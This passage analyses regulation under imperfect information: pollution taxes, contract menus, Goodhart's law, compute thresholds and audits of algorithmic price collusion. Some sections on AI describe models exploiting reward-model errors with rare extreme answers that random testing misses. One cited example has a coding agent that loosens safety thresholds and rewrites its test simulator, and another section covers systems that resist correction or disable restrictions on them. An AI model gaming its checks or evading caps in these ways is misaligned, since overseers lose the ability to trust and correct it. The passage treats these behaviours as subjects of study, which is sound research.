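The tax brought pollution about nine-tenths of the way from its unregulated level to the efficient one. The subsidy cut did just as well, although it could have failed in theory, because once pollution passed about 26 units, the students had lost the whole subsidy and had no further reason to limit pollution. Taking away a benefit may be more practical than fining a firm that can't pay, at least where the benefit is large.

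The exemption rewards conduct that a regulator can easily verify, and farmers might see it as fairer because those who install the equipment don't pay for a neighbour's pollution. The exemption kept pollution almost as low but roughly halved the social gain. Many students bought the equipment to protect their subsidy when farming less intensively would have been cheaper.

But if the five firms can talk and decide together, they take all five charges into account, so in the earlier example another unit of emissions costs them 10 instead of 2. Their best joint plan is to emit nothing. With the rebate, each firm would collect 64 for doing no business, twice the 32 it would earn at the efficient level, while society would lose the entire net benefit of 160.

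Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2002), in *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, observed this kind of collusion. They tested Segerson's proposals with and without free discussion among the polluters. Without discussion, a tax with a subsidy for pollution below the target met that target, though individuals did not choose the emissions the theory predicts. The fixed penalty and the combined scheme missed it. With discussion, groups under the tax and subsidy cut pollution far too much, while the other two schemes worked noticeably better. That fits the five-firm example, in which firms that are each stuck at 10 units need a way to agree to cut back together.

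*Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) also found that emissions were close to the efficient level when participants could not communicate and well below it when they could. The paper showed that a suitably scaled tax restores efficiency. In the five-firm example, dividing the tax by five gives a charge of 0.4 per unit. Firms that cooperate then choose 8 units each, and the total charge equals the damage. But firms that don't cooperate choose 9.6, so the regulator has to know whether firms are colluding before it can set the rate. *Nonpoint source pollution*, an experiment with a tax of this kind, found that the tax reduced emissions when participants could talk freely.

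A regulator that doesn't know the right tax rate can adjust it until pollution meets a standard. *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies* (Vossler, Suter and Poe, 2013) reports experiments in which pollution met the standard on average, but the tax rates that achieved this varied considerably with the design of the policy. Real polluters also differ from one another more than the students in Palm-Forster's groups did, and *Ambient-based pollution mechanisms* (Suter, Vossler and Poe, 2009) reports that the mix of large and small firms affects the results, contrary to the theory.

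### Menus that make firms reveal themselves

A regulator that sees everything a firm does may still not know what else the firm could have done. If a firm says a clean-up would be ruinously expensive, the regulator cannot be sure this is true, because only the firm knows its costs. David Baron and Roger Myerson solved a version of this problem for monopolies in 1982. In their model, the regulator offers a menu of contracts designed so that each firm prefers the one meant for a firm with its costs.

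Suppose an agency pays a firm to clean up q units of waste, which is worth 10q − q²/2 to the public. The firm's cost is either 2 or 4 per unit, with equal probability. An agency that knew the cost would buy 8 units from the cheap firm for 16 and 6 units from the expensive one for 24. If the agency offers these contracts without knowing the cost, the cheap firm will pretend to be expensive and collect 24 for work that costs it 12.

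The best menu for the public offers 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. The cheap firm earns 8 from either contract, so it is willing to take the larger one. The expensive firm breaks even on the smaller contract and would lose 8 on the larger, so each firm's choice reveals its cost.

Getting this information reduces the public's net benefit in two ways. The cheap firm keeps a profit of 8, which economists call an *information rent*. The expensive firm cleans up only 4 units instead of 6, because a larger contract would tempt the cheap firm more and raise its rent. The average net benefit is 20, compared with 25 for an agency that knew the cost. Of the 5 lost, the rent accounts for 4 and the smaller clean-up for 1. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, show that a regulator's loss always divides into these two parts, and that the first counts for less if the regulator also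 cares about the firm's profit.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the approach to regulators that can audit a firm's costs but can't tell whether the firm tried to keep them down. Efficient firms choose a fixed price, which lets them keep whatever they save. Less efficient firms choose a contract that reimburses part of their costs, which gives them less reason to economise.

To design such a menu, the regulator has to know how likely each type of firm is. Guo and Shmaya drop this requirement and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If the regulator cares only about consumers, that policy is a price cap. If it gives equal weight to the firm's profit, the best policy is a subsidy per unit sold, with a limit on the total subsidy. This approach may suit new industries, where nobody has a sound basis for estimating those probabilities.

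In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026), Fryer proposes letting AI companies choose between two regulatory tracks. On the first, a company opens itself to a certified auditor and faces lighter rules. On the second, it discloses nothing but is liable for all the harm it causes. Safe companies should choose the audit, and dangerous ones should choose liability.

Fryer argues that current laws do harm because they ignore companies' incentives. As evidence, he says that legal risk has led companies he works with to drop hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did. This is one adviser's account of his own clients, and confirming it would require data on their hiring.

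The menu works only if the audit is accurate. Suppose a safe company expects to cause $5 million of harm a year and a dangerous one $50 million. An audit costs either company $2 million, plus a penalty of $100 million if the auditor finds it dangerous. The dangerous company will avoid the audit only if the auditor would find it dangerous at least 48% of the time. The safe company will choose the audit only if the auditor would wrongly find it dangerous at most 3% of the time. If dangerous systems behave well during audits, their owners will choose the audit too, and the regulator won't be able to tell from a company's choice whether it is dangerous.

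As Becker's condition showed, liability is weak when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose the dangerous company's $50 million is a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster, and the company is worth $100 million. It then expects to pay only $5 million. It may well choose the liability track, as Fryer intends, but it will bear only a tenth of the cost of its risks. A menu also can't reveal what a company doesn't know about its own system.

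### When regulation changes what the regulator can learn

In the models above, the rules affect what firms do but do not change the regulator's instruments. In Warren and Wilkening's model of "regulatory fog", the agency learns nothing about the factory's state while the rule is in force.

Using the figures from the earlier example, including the 5% chance per period that the factory switches state, assume the rule costs 10% of the harm it prevents. An agency that always saw the past state would regulate about half the time, and its average loss per period, from the rule and from occasional pollution, would be 7.5% of the harm. An agency that cannot reliably observe the factory regulates in every period and loses 10%.

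If the rule costs 30% of the harm, even an agency that learns nothing while the rule is in force eventually lifts it. Just after seeing pollution, the agency puts the chance that the factory would pollute again at 95%, and under the rule this estimate drifts slowly towards 50%. By Warren and Wilkening's formula, the agency should lift the rule after 12 periods, when there is still a 63% chance that the factory will pollute at once. A fully informed agency lifts the rule only after seeing the good state, when the chance is 5%. Deregulation by the uninformed agency is therefore followed by immediate pollution more often, and a public that sees this may conclude that the rule was needed all along.

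Warren and Wilkening also consider small trials, such as lifting the rule in one district. A trial costs less than full deregulation but provides less information, so the agency should run one only if it is both cheap and informative enough. Even with trials, rules last longer than they would under full information.

*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) examines a regulator that chooses the strength of its rules and the quality of its monitoring together. Two groups of producers specialise in opposite directions. Their average activity is easy to predict, but it is the same whichever direction each group takes, so the regulator can't use it to tell which group needs a public service. The specialisation also exposes households to risks they can't insure. The regulator can charge producers for the differences between them and pay for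 a signal about which direction each group has taken.

The choice of charge and the choice of monitoring affect each other. In Jaag's model, the value of knowing the direction is proportional to the square of the difference between the groups, so a charge that halves the difference cuts the value of perfect monitoring to a quarter. If that value falls from 8 to 2 and monitoring costs 3, the regulator should stop monitoring. Good monitoring, in turn, makes specialisation more useful and so favours a lower charge.

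As a result, the best policy can change abruptly. Jaag proves that under certain conditions a small change in circumstances should move the regulator directly from a high charge with no monitoring to a lower charge with monitoring. A regulator that improves its policy by small steps could miss the better combination, because slightly more monitoring may not be worth its cost while the charge stays high.

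Jaag also compares purchased monitoring with certification and with producers' own reports backed by random audits. Certification and truthful reports reveal the same facts, but a regulator that relies on reports should set a higher charge, because the more producers specialise, the more it has to spend on audits to deter lies.

These theorems cover only one kind of network, with two groups of equal size, and Jaag offers no data on how often real regulators face such a choice. They also assume that the assessors who calculate the charge keep each producer's records from the regulator. If the regulator could easily read those records, it would know what each group had done and would not need the signal.

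## Results on optimisation when harm goes unmeasured

In most of the models above, a firm makes one choice and the regulator has some signal about it. Real firms do many things, and a regulator can usually measure only a few of them. A strong incentive to improve what the regulator measures may then increase unmeasured harm.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Suppose a plant's maintenance crew looks after the chimney filters and the underground pipes. An inspector measures the smoke, but nobody measures the leaks. An extra hour on the filters prevents $400 of harm to the public, and an extra hour on the pipes prevents $800. The crew already does some of each, because breakdowns cost the plant money. If the regulator now rewards work on the filters, the crew does more of it, and each extra hour on the filters takes half an hour away from the pipes. That hour prevents $400 of harm from smoke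 but allows $400 more harm from leaks, so the regulator does best to offer no reward for filter work.

More generally, let v₁ and v₂ be the value to the public of an hour on the measured task and on the unmeasured one, and let c be the time that each extra hour on the measured task takes from the other. If the plant is indifferent to risk, the best reward per hour is

v₁ − c v₂.

If an extra hour on the filters takes 15 minutes from the pipes, the reward should be $200. If it takes 45 minutes, the regulator should instead charge the plant $200 for working on its filters. The reward should exceed $400 if doing one task helps with the other, for instance because the crew checks the pipes on its way to the filters.

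Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the general theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentive pay. More accurate smoke readings would not change the answer in the example either. The regulator would do better to measure the leaks, even roughly, or to require a separate crew for the pipes. That would bring c down to zero and make the full $400 the right reward again. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a similar shift in the theory, from pay alone to the many non-financial instruments that firms use alongside it.

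### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The more familiar version, about measures that become targets, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let G be the true value of an option and let M be a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. They differ by an error ξ:

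M = G + ξ.

Anyone who picks the options with the highest M is selecting for a high true value G and also for a large error ξ. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. Each then contributes half of the score on average, so a system that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. High scores overstate the true value on average, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it does so extremely slowly.

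Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the true value. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is k, the expected true value of a high scorer is about

M × (a + k) / (a + b + 2k).

They prove that the true value keeps rising with the score if a is greater than b. Otherwise, the fraction can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, a system that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1. The covariance is negative when whatever raises the score also does damage, as when a factory spends its safety budget on preparing for inspections, or a bank picks the risk model that makes its riskiest loans look safest.

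Large errors can also spoil a proxy when they are independent of the true value. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline. Suppose half of all systems are safe (G = 1), half are unsafe (G = 0), and a regulator sees only the score. The table gives the chance that a system with a given score is safe, for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which errors start at 1 and doubling an error makes it 16 times less likely.

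| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 59% |

A safe system needs an error of 10 to score 11, and an unsafe one needs an error of 11. Under the normal distribution, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times less likely than an error of 10, so a system that scores 11 is almost certainly safe. Under the power law, it is only about a third less likely, so the score contains little information about safety. If a regulator licensed only the systems with the highest scores, the share that were safe would be little more than the 50% it could get by choosing at random.

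El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same pattern for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected true value stops rising, and with power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average. If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives more general theorems for independent errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, choosing only options that score above a rising threshold eventually does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

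El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective a regulator can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, the limit is about the top 48%, and with a correlation of 0.99 it is about the top 14%. But in one of their own examples, where both quantities follow power laws, the rule puts the danger point at the top 1 in 256, while the harm appears only around the top 1 in 4 million. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the safe limit.

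If the error depends on the true value, knowing the error's tail is also not enough to predict the effect of optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, yet the expected true value falls without limit as the score is pushed higher. This happens because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors and so get the most extreme scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter tail can make matters worse. When options of low value tend to have large errors, the expected true value shrinks roughly as 1/M² for one heavy-tailed error and as 1/M⁴ for a lighter-tailed one.

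These results matter for how companies train language models. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. They add a penalty for departing from the original language model, which is meant to stop the new model from exploiting mistakes in the predicted ratings. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty gives no guarantee of this if those mistakes have a heavy tail. For example, a model could answer exactly as before except in one case in a million, when it gives an answer with a predicted rating of a billion. Its average predicted rating would rise by about 1,000, but its behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no better. A tester who drew 3,000 answers at random would almost certainly find nothing unusual.

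Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers written by a language model. The ratings mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. This is only partly reassuring, because their favourable theorems also require the errors to be independent of true value, and they think real errors are not. A model that learns to please its grader would break that assumption.

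### When the objective leaves something out

A proxy may also omit something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early formal account of this case. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

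Their example is a platform whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its algorithm maximises only revenue and the quality of engagement. It may reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20, before ending at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. The early gains are real, so anyone who judged the algorithm by them would have kept it running.

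Under the second theorem, total value falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A floor under that attribute therefore limits the loss. For example, a nature reserve closed to factories protects some wildlife even if nobody counts the animals.

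Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under certain conditions. The first is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement, but this requires the machine to protect things its designers never listed. The second is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This guarantees small improvements if the machine never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and leaves people free to make the updates. If the machine may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

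The second remedy is less useful to a regulator with poor signals. In the model, people observe the complete state of the world before each update, including the attributes they left out of the objective because they couldn't specify everything. To apply the remedy to the platform, someone would have to notice that well-being had fallen from 7 to 5 and was about to fall further. More frequent updates don't help if nobody can measure well-being.

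### Whether optimisation itself needs a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never produces exactly the behaviour the objective specifies, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. If the gap has a heavy tail, further optimisation will eventually do harm. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can calculate the tail and predict when that harm will begin. They conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit, and suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

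The conclusion doesn't follow just from not knowing where the breaking point is. If nobody can locate it, there may not be one, as with the normal errors above. The decision then depends on the probability of passing it and on how much would be gained or lost. Suppose another round of training gains 1 if it stays short of the breaking point and loses 1,000 if it goes past. Developers should stop if the chance of going past is more than about 0.1%. If the loss is only 10, the threshold rises to about 9%. Maier and colleagues argue separately that the loss would be permanent, because a capable system would resist correction. Their case for a limit depends much more on that claim than on the breaking point being unknown.

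Not knowing the breaking point also makes it hard to set the limit. Stopping early leaves a safety margin only if developers know roughly where that point is. A strict limit lowers the chance of passing it, which may justify having one, but nobody could certify that the limit was strict enough.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers better support for limits. It gives conditions under which a very capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce the number of outages and pass simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then rewrites the simulator, neither of which an incompetent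 agent could do.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designers supply, optimising some proxy to some moderate level beats not optimising. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the level. The result about catastrophe also relies on a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. They relax this only to let similar outcomes share a value.

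These results leave open how much optimisation is too much. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They treat an estimate of how much optimisation that would take as a separate matter, and they take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Most of the Goodhart theorems likewise describe what happens as the score grows without limit, and a real system might stop well before that.

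Maier and colleagues also go too far in treating the true goal as inaccessible because it has no formula. People can judge whether an answer is helpful without being able to define helpfulness. A developer could have people rate a random sample of answers after each round of training, and stop when the ratings fall while the proxy is still rising. This would catch harm that is common, gradual and reversible, but it would probably miss a rare disaster. A cap on what the system may do would limit the damage from such a disaster at any level of optimisation, as in the licensing example, provided the system can't get around the cap. Kovarik and colleagues list ways a powerful system might do so, such as acting through people, building other systems or disabling the restriction. The case for limiting optimisation itself is therefore strongest when the harm would be sudden and permanent and nobody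 can trust the caps.

### Averages that hide local harm

A regulator can also use a poor proxy to judge its own work. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulates an online network of 240 users in six communities, with about 28 users acting as "bridges" between communities. Each user posts harmless, productive or dangerous content and learns by trial and error how boldly to behave. The regulator sees only the labels from an error-prone classifier, not the content's true type.

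Itkin ran the simulation 50 times for each of four classifiers and compared two measures of success. *Usefulness* is the average payoff of all users. *Governance loss* combines dangerous activity missed at the bridges, bridge users wrongly flagged, and the cost of enforcement. The error columns below give shares of all bridge users.

| Classifier | Usefulness | Wrongly flagged | Dangerous but missed | Governance loss |
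|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.213 | 0% | 0% | 0.039 |
| Moderate errors | 2.212 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.056 |
| Many false alarms | 2.216 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 0.088 |
| Many misses | 2.211 | 5.3% | 15.2% | 0.057 |

When there were many false alarms, governance loss more than doubled while usefulness stayed the same. Itkin concludes that overall measures can hide harm to the few users who hold a network together. This is plausible in general, since the average falls by only about 1% if a policy destroys a tenth of the value that 28 users produce and doesn't affect the other 212.

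The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In Itkin's formula for punishment, the labels matter only through a multiplier that increases the punishment of suspicious bridge users, and this experiment sets the multiplier to 1. The labels therefore had no effect on anyone's chance of punishment, so they could not affect usefulness. Governance loss rose because it includes the classifier's errors directly. The classifier also had the same error rates throughout the network, so an accuracy check on a random sample of users would have found the problem.

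Later experiments in the paper tested whether bridges deserve special attention. When users influenced only their immediate neighbours, dangerous content placed at bridges spread no further than content placed elsewhere. When Itkin let it pass from user to user, where it started made a large difference in some settings, and that difference depended on how many connections the user had. A platform can easily count connections, so it could check its classifier's errors separately for its best-connected users.

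In another experiment, the regulator learned for itself how heavily to target bridges. Itkin's reward penalised false alarms so that the regulator would target bridges less when false alarms became common, but it didn't. The number of false alarms depended on the classifier and not on the targeting, so the regulator gained nothing by targeting bridges less.

### Legal rules as proxies

Laws use proxies because their purposes are often hard to enforce directly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and police than an order to drive safely, although it forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The governance misspecification problem* explains that when such a proxy stops serving the rule's purpose, the rule may cover things it should leave alone, miss things it should cover, or both.

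Sometimes the regulated party finds a way around the wording. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were technically never in orbit. In other cases the technology changes without anyone trying to evade the rule. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, ending at 85,000 million.

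Rules for AI often use a *compute threshold*, a number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The number of operations is a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is. Developers can count it easily, but its relation to danger changes over time.

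*The governance misspecification problem* cites a fall in the cost of training a basic image classifier from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 50 comes from needing fewer operations or from other savings. If that whole factor came from needing fewer operations, a model that required 10²⁶ operations at first would need only 2 × 10²⁴ four years later for the same capability, and would escape the rule. Cheaper hardware would also bring more developers above the threshold with models that were no longer exceptional. One image classifier is a poor guide to the speed of this change, though the direction is clear.

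Developers may also respond to the threshold, as with the filters and the pipes, by cutting the measured quantity and putting more effort into what the rule leaves out, such as better data or more computation when the model is in use. How far they go depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. They have little reason to redesign a model to avoid filing a report, but a strong reason to do so to avoid a ban. After the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its leading chips to comply and sold the modified versions there. A year later the government restricted those too.

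The article recommends using fewer proxies, writing a rule's purpose into its text, reviewing whether the rule still works and updating it quickly. It concedes that little empirical evidence exists on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Rapid updating resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, but in their model an update can change which attributes the proxy includes. The US government updated the numbers in its computer export rules but kept the same measure until 2006. By the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine could serve the rules' purpose.

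## Audits that test an algorithm's data without opening it

The number of training operations is a weak proxy because a developer can lower it without making a model safer. Regulators would do better with a measure that is hard for a firm to satisfy without behaving well. The most developed example is for algorithms that sellers use to set prices.

Pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without anyone agreeing to fix them. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, programs that learned by trial and error kept prices high by answering a rival's price cut with one of their own. Other researchers dispute how often this happens. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that reading the source code of such a program would reveal no intent to collude. American courts generally look for an agreement between sellers, so high prices that algorithms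 reach without one are usually legal.

### Defining collusion by what a seller's data show

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that requires no access to the seller's code or knowledge of its intentions. They doubt that testing the program on simulated markets would work, because a seller could hide collusion from the tests, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Their audit uses data from real sales instead. A seller counts as non-collusive if, given what its rivals charged, its prices were close to the most profitable ones available. A colluding seller gives up sales it could win by undercutting its rivals, and its data reveal the lost profit.

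The measure of that loss is *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller posted, the auditor asks how much more some other price would have earned over the same rounds. Suppose a seller with no cost per unit can charge 5, 8 or 10, and earns these profits per round:

| | Price 5 | Price 8 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 busy rounds | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 40 quiet rounds | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The seller posts 10 in the busy rounds and 5 in the quiet ones. In the 60 rounds at 10 it earned 6 a round, and a price of 8 would have earned 7. That is a loss of 1 in 60% of rounds, or 0.6 a round on average. In the 40 rounds at 5, no other price would have done better, so the total regret is 0.6. In general, calibrated regret is

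the sum over posted prices p of (share of rounds at p) × (best average profit in those rounds − average profit at p).

A weaker standard, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's total profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The seller in the example averaged 5.2 a round. The best single price, either 5 or 8, would have averaged 4.6, so the seller has no regret by this standard. The seller overcharges in busy rounds, but this standard doesn't detect it because knowing which rounds are busy still lets the seller earn more than any single price would.

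The audit still lets sellers use what they know. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, without colluding, because demand is higher. Calibrated regret requires only that each price be a good choice for the rounds in which the seller used it.

The comparison holds rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores retaliation. A seller that keeps its price at 10 because a cut would start a price war has regret, even if the high price is more profitable in the long run. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions, but passing the audit in effect requires this. Hartline and colleagues think the requirement is reasonable because programs that meet it already exist. They concede that a seller can fail the audit without colluding, for example by overcharging out of ignorance.

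### The records and the amount of data

To calculate regret, the auditor has to know what a price of 8 would have earned in rounds when the seller charged 10. The seller therefore keeps three records for each round: the probability with which its algorithm chose each possible price, the price it posted, and the quantity it sold. Suppose the algorithm posts 8 with 2% probability in every round. The auditor counts each unit sold at 8 as 50 units of demand at that price, and counts none in all other rounds. On average this gives the correct demand. The seller also has to prove that it drew its prices with the stated probabilities, which it can do with standard cryptography.

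The regulator sets a tolerated level of regret, r. The auditor estimates the seller's regret, adds a margin for error, and passes the seller if the result is at most 2r. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, a minimum probability m for every price, and a confidence of 1 − α, the audit is accurate after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

rounds. A seller whose true regret is at most r then passes with the chosen confidence, provided it kept the required data. A seller whose regret is at least 2r under every cost the regulator considers possible fails with the same confidence.

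Competent algorithms can pass the audit, because computer scientists have known for years how to build programs whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do. Hartline and colleagues also give a simple way to adapt other good programs. The seller posts a random price in a small share of rounds, km, and follows the original program in the rest. This adds at most km to regret when profits lie between 0 and 1, as long as the program still works well when it skips some rounds at random.

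The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. With 10 possible prices, a highest price of 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds if the seller posts every price at least 1% of the time. But the random prices could then add 0.1 to the seller's regret, twice the tolerance. Lowering the minimum to 0.25% reduces the possible increase to 0.025 but raises the requirement to about 107 billion rounds. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a better analysis might reduce them.

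### Steering an algorithm towards high prices

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that sellers try every price, because some sellers have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. The auditor calculates *pessimistic calibrated regret* by assuming that demand at each untried price is the highest the data allow.

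Suppose the seller in the example occasionally tries every price in quiet rounds. In busy rounds it usually posts 10, occasionally posts 5 and never posts 8, and it sells one unit each time it posts 5. Demand at 8 can't be higher than demand at 5, so the auditor assumes that a price of 8 would also have sold one unit in each busy round, earning 8. The estimated regret rises from 0.6 to about 1.2. A seller may therefore withhold information, but doing so raises its estimated regret. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient than this one and still reliably fail sellers with high regret. Their proof is another two-world argument, because the auditor can't distinguish the true demand from the least favourable demand that fits the same data.

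They also strengthen the case against the best-in-hindsight standard. Many common learning programs choose whichever action has the highest total profit so far, and a rival can exploit their reliance on old results. Hartline works through an example in which a program chooses among three actions. For the first 500 rounds, its rival plays so that the second action would lose 1 a round. The rival then changes its play so that the second action would gain 1 a round. But these gains take another 500 rounds to offset the earlier losses in the program's totals. For nearly all of that time, the program plays the third action, which earns nothing, while the rival collects 2 a round.

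No single action, played in all 1,000 rounds, would have earned the program more than it got, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. A program that minimises calibrated regret separately evaluates the rounds in which it played the third action. It soon calculates that the second action would have earned more in those rounds, and switches to it.

In Hartline and colleagues' pricing version, the customers are the victims. One seller steers the other into charging above the competitive level for a constant fraction of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could under competition, and both would pass an audit based on best-in-hindsight regret. Neither needs private information about demand.

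A rival can sometimes steer even a program with low calibrated regret towards high prices, but the rival then has high calibrated regret and fails the audit. The regulator therefore has to audit every seller in the market. Even then, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that testing each seller's record separately can, under some conditions, miss coordination between agents built on the same AI model.

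The audit also judges only what a program did, not what it might have done. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a non-collusive one, and ends up using the non-collusive one, the seller passes. Schneider's monitor had the same limit because it too covered only a single run. A regulator with more access could learn more. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) consider an auditor who can query frozen copies of the firms' pricing policies and map how they respond to one another. In simulated markets, some features of this map were strongly correlated with a standard profit-based measure of collusion.

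### How hidden costs return

The most important remaining gap is that the regulator knows only a range for the seller's costs. It judges the seller by whichever cost in that range makes the seller's regret lowest. In the example, the seller sells 0.6 units per busy round at a price of 10 and 0.875 units at a price of 8. If each unit cost 4, the seller would earn 3.6 at the higher price and 3.5 at the lower one. The regret of 0.6 would disappear, and charging 10 would look like honest competition.

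So the regulator no longer has to know the seller's intentions, but its verdict depends on the seller's costs, which only the seller knows. A seller with low costs can therefore collect extra money by pretending they are high, as the low-cost firm did in the earlier clean-up example. The most the seller can gain depends on the highest cost the regulator is willing to believe.

A seller can pass the audit without lying about its cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each using a simple learning program that had the correct cost. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but in most of the 100 runs the programs settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, but only about 0.003 when calculated with a cost of 0.3. If the audit failed sellers whose regret was above 0.006, a regulator who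 knew the true cost would catch this seller, but one who thought the cost might be 0.3 would not.

The same simulation shows how far the audit's formal guarantee is from practical use. It ran for a million rounds, with 19 possible prices and random experiments in 1% of rounds. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of error of about 150, though no price was above 0.95. The comparison with the threshold left this margin out, and no seller could have passed with it included. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent sales.

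Sellers can also ignore information they have. If the seller in the example charged 8 in every round, it would have no calibrated regret, because no other single price would have earned more. An auditor who couldn't tell busy rounds from quiet ones wouldn't discover that customers in quiet rounds should have paid 5.

Hartline and colleagues recommend a conventional investigation to narrow the range of plausible costs. A regulator could also require companies that supply pricing software to record the costs sellers enter. Both remedies bring back some of the work the audit was meant to avoid, though checking a cost is usually easier than establishing intent.

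### Making AI providers bet on their own models

Regret can reveal collusion because a colluding seller passes up immediate profit. Most harmful conduct doesn't require giving up profit. A factory that dumps waste because dumping is cheapest has no regret, and neither does a company that sells an unsafe AI model because safety work is expensive. In these cases the regulator has to test for the harm directly, and the provider knows more about its product than the test reveals.

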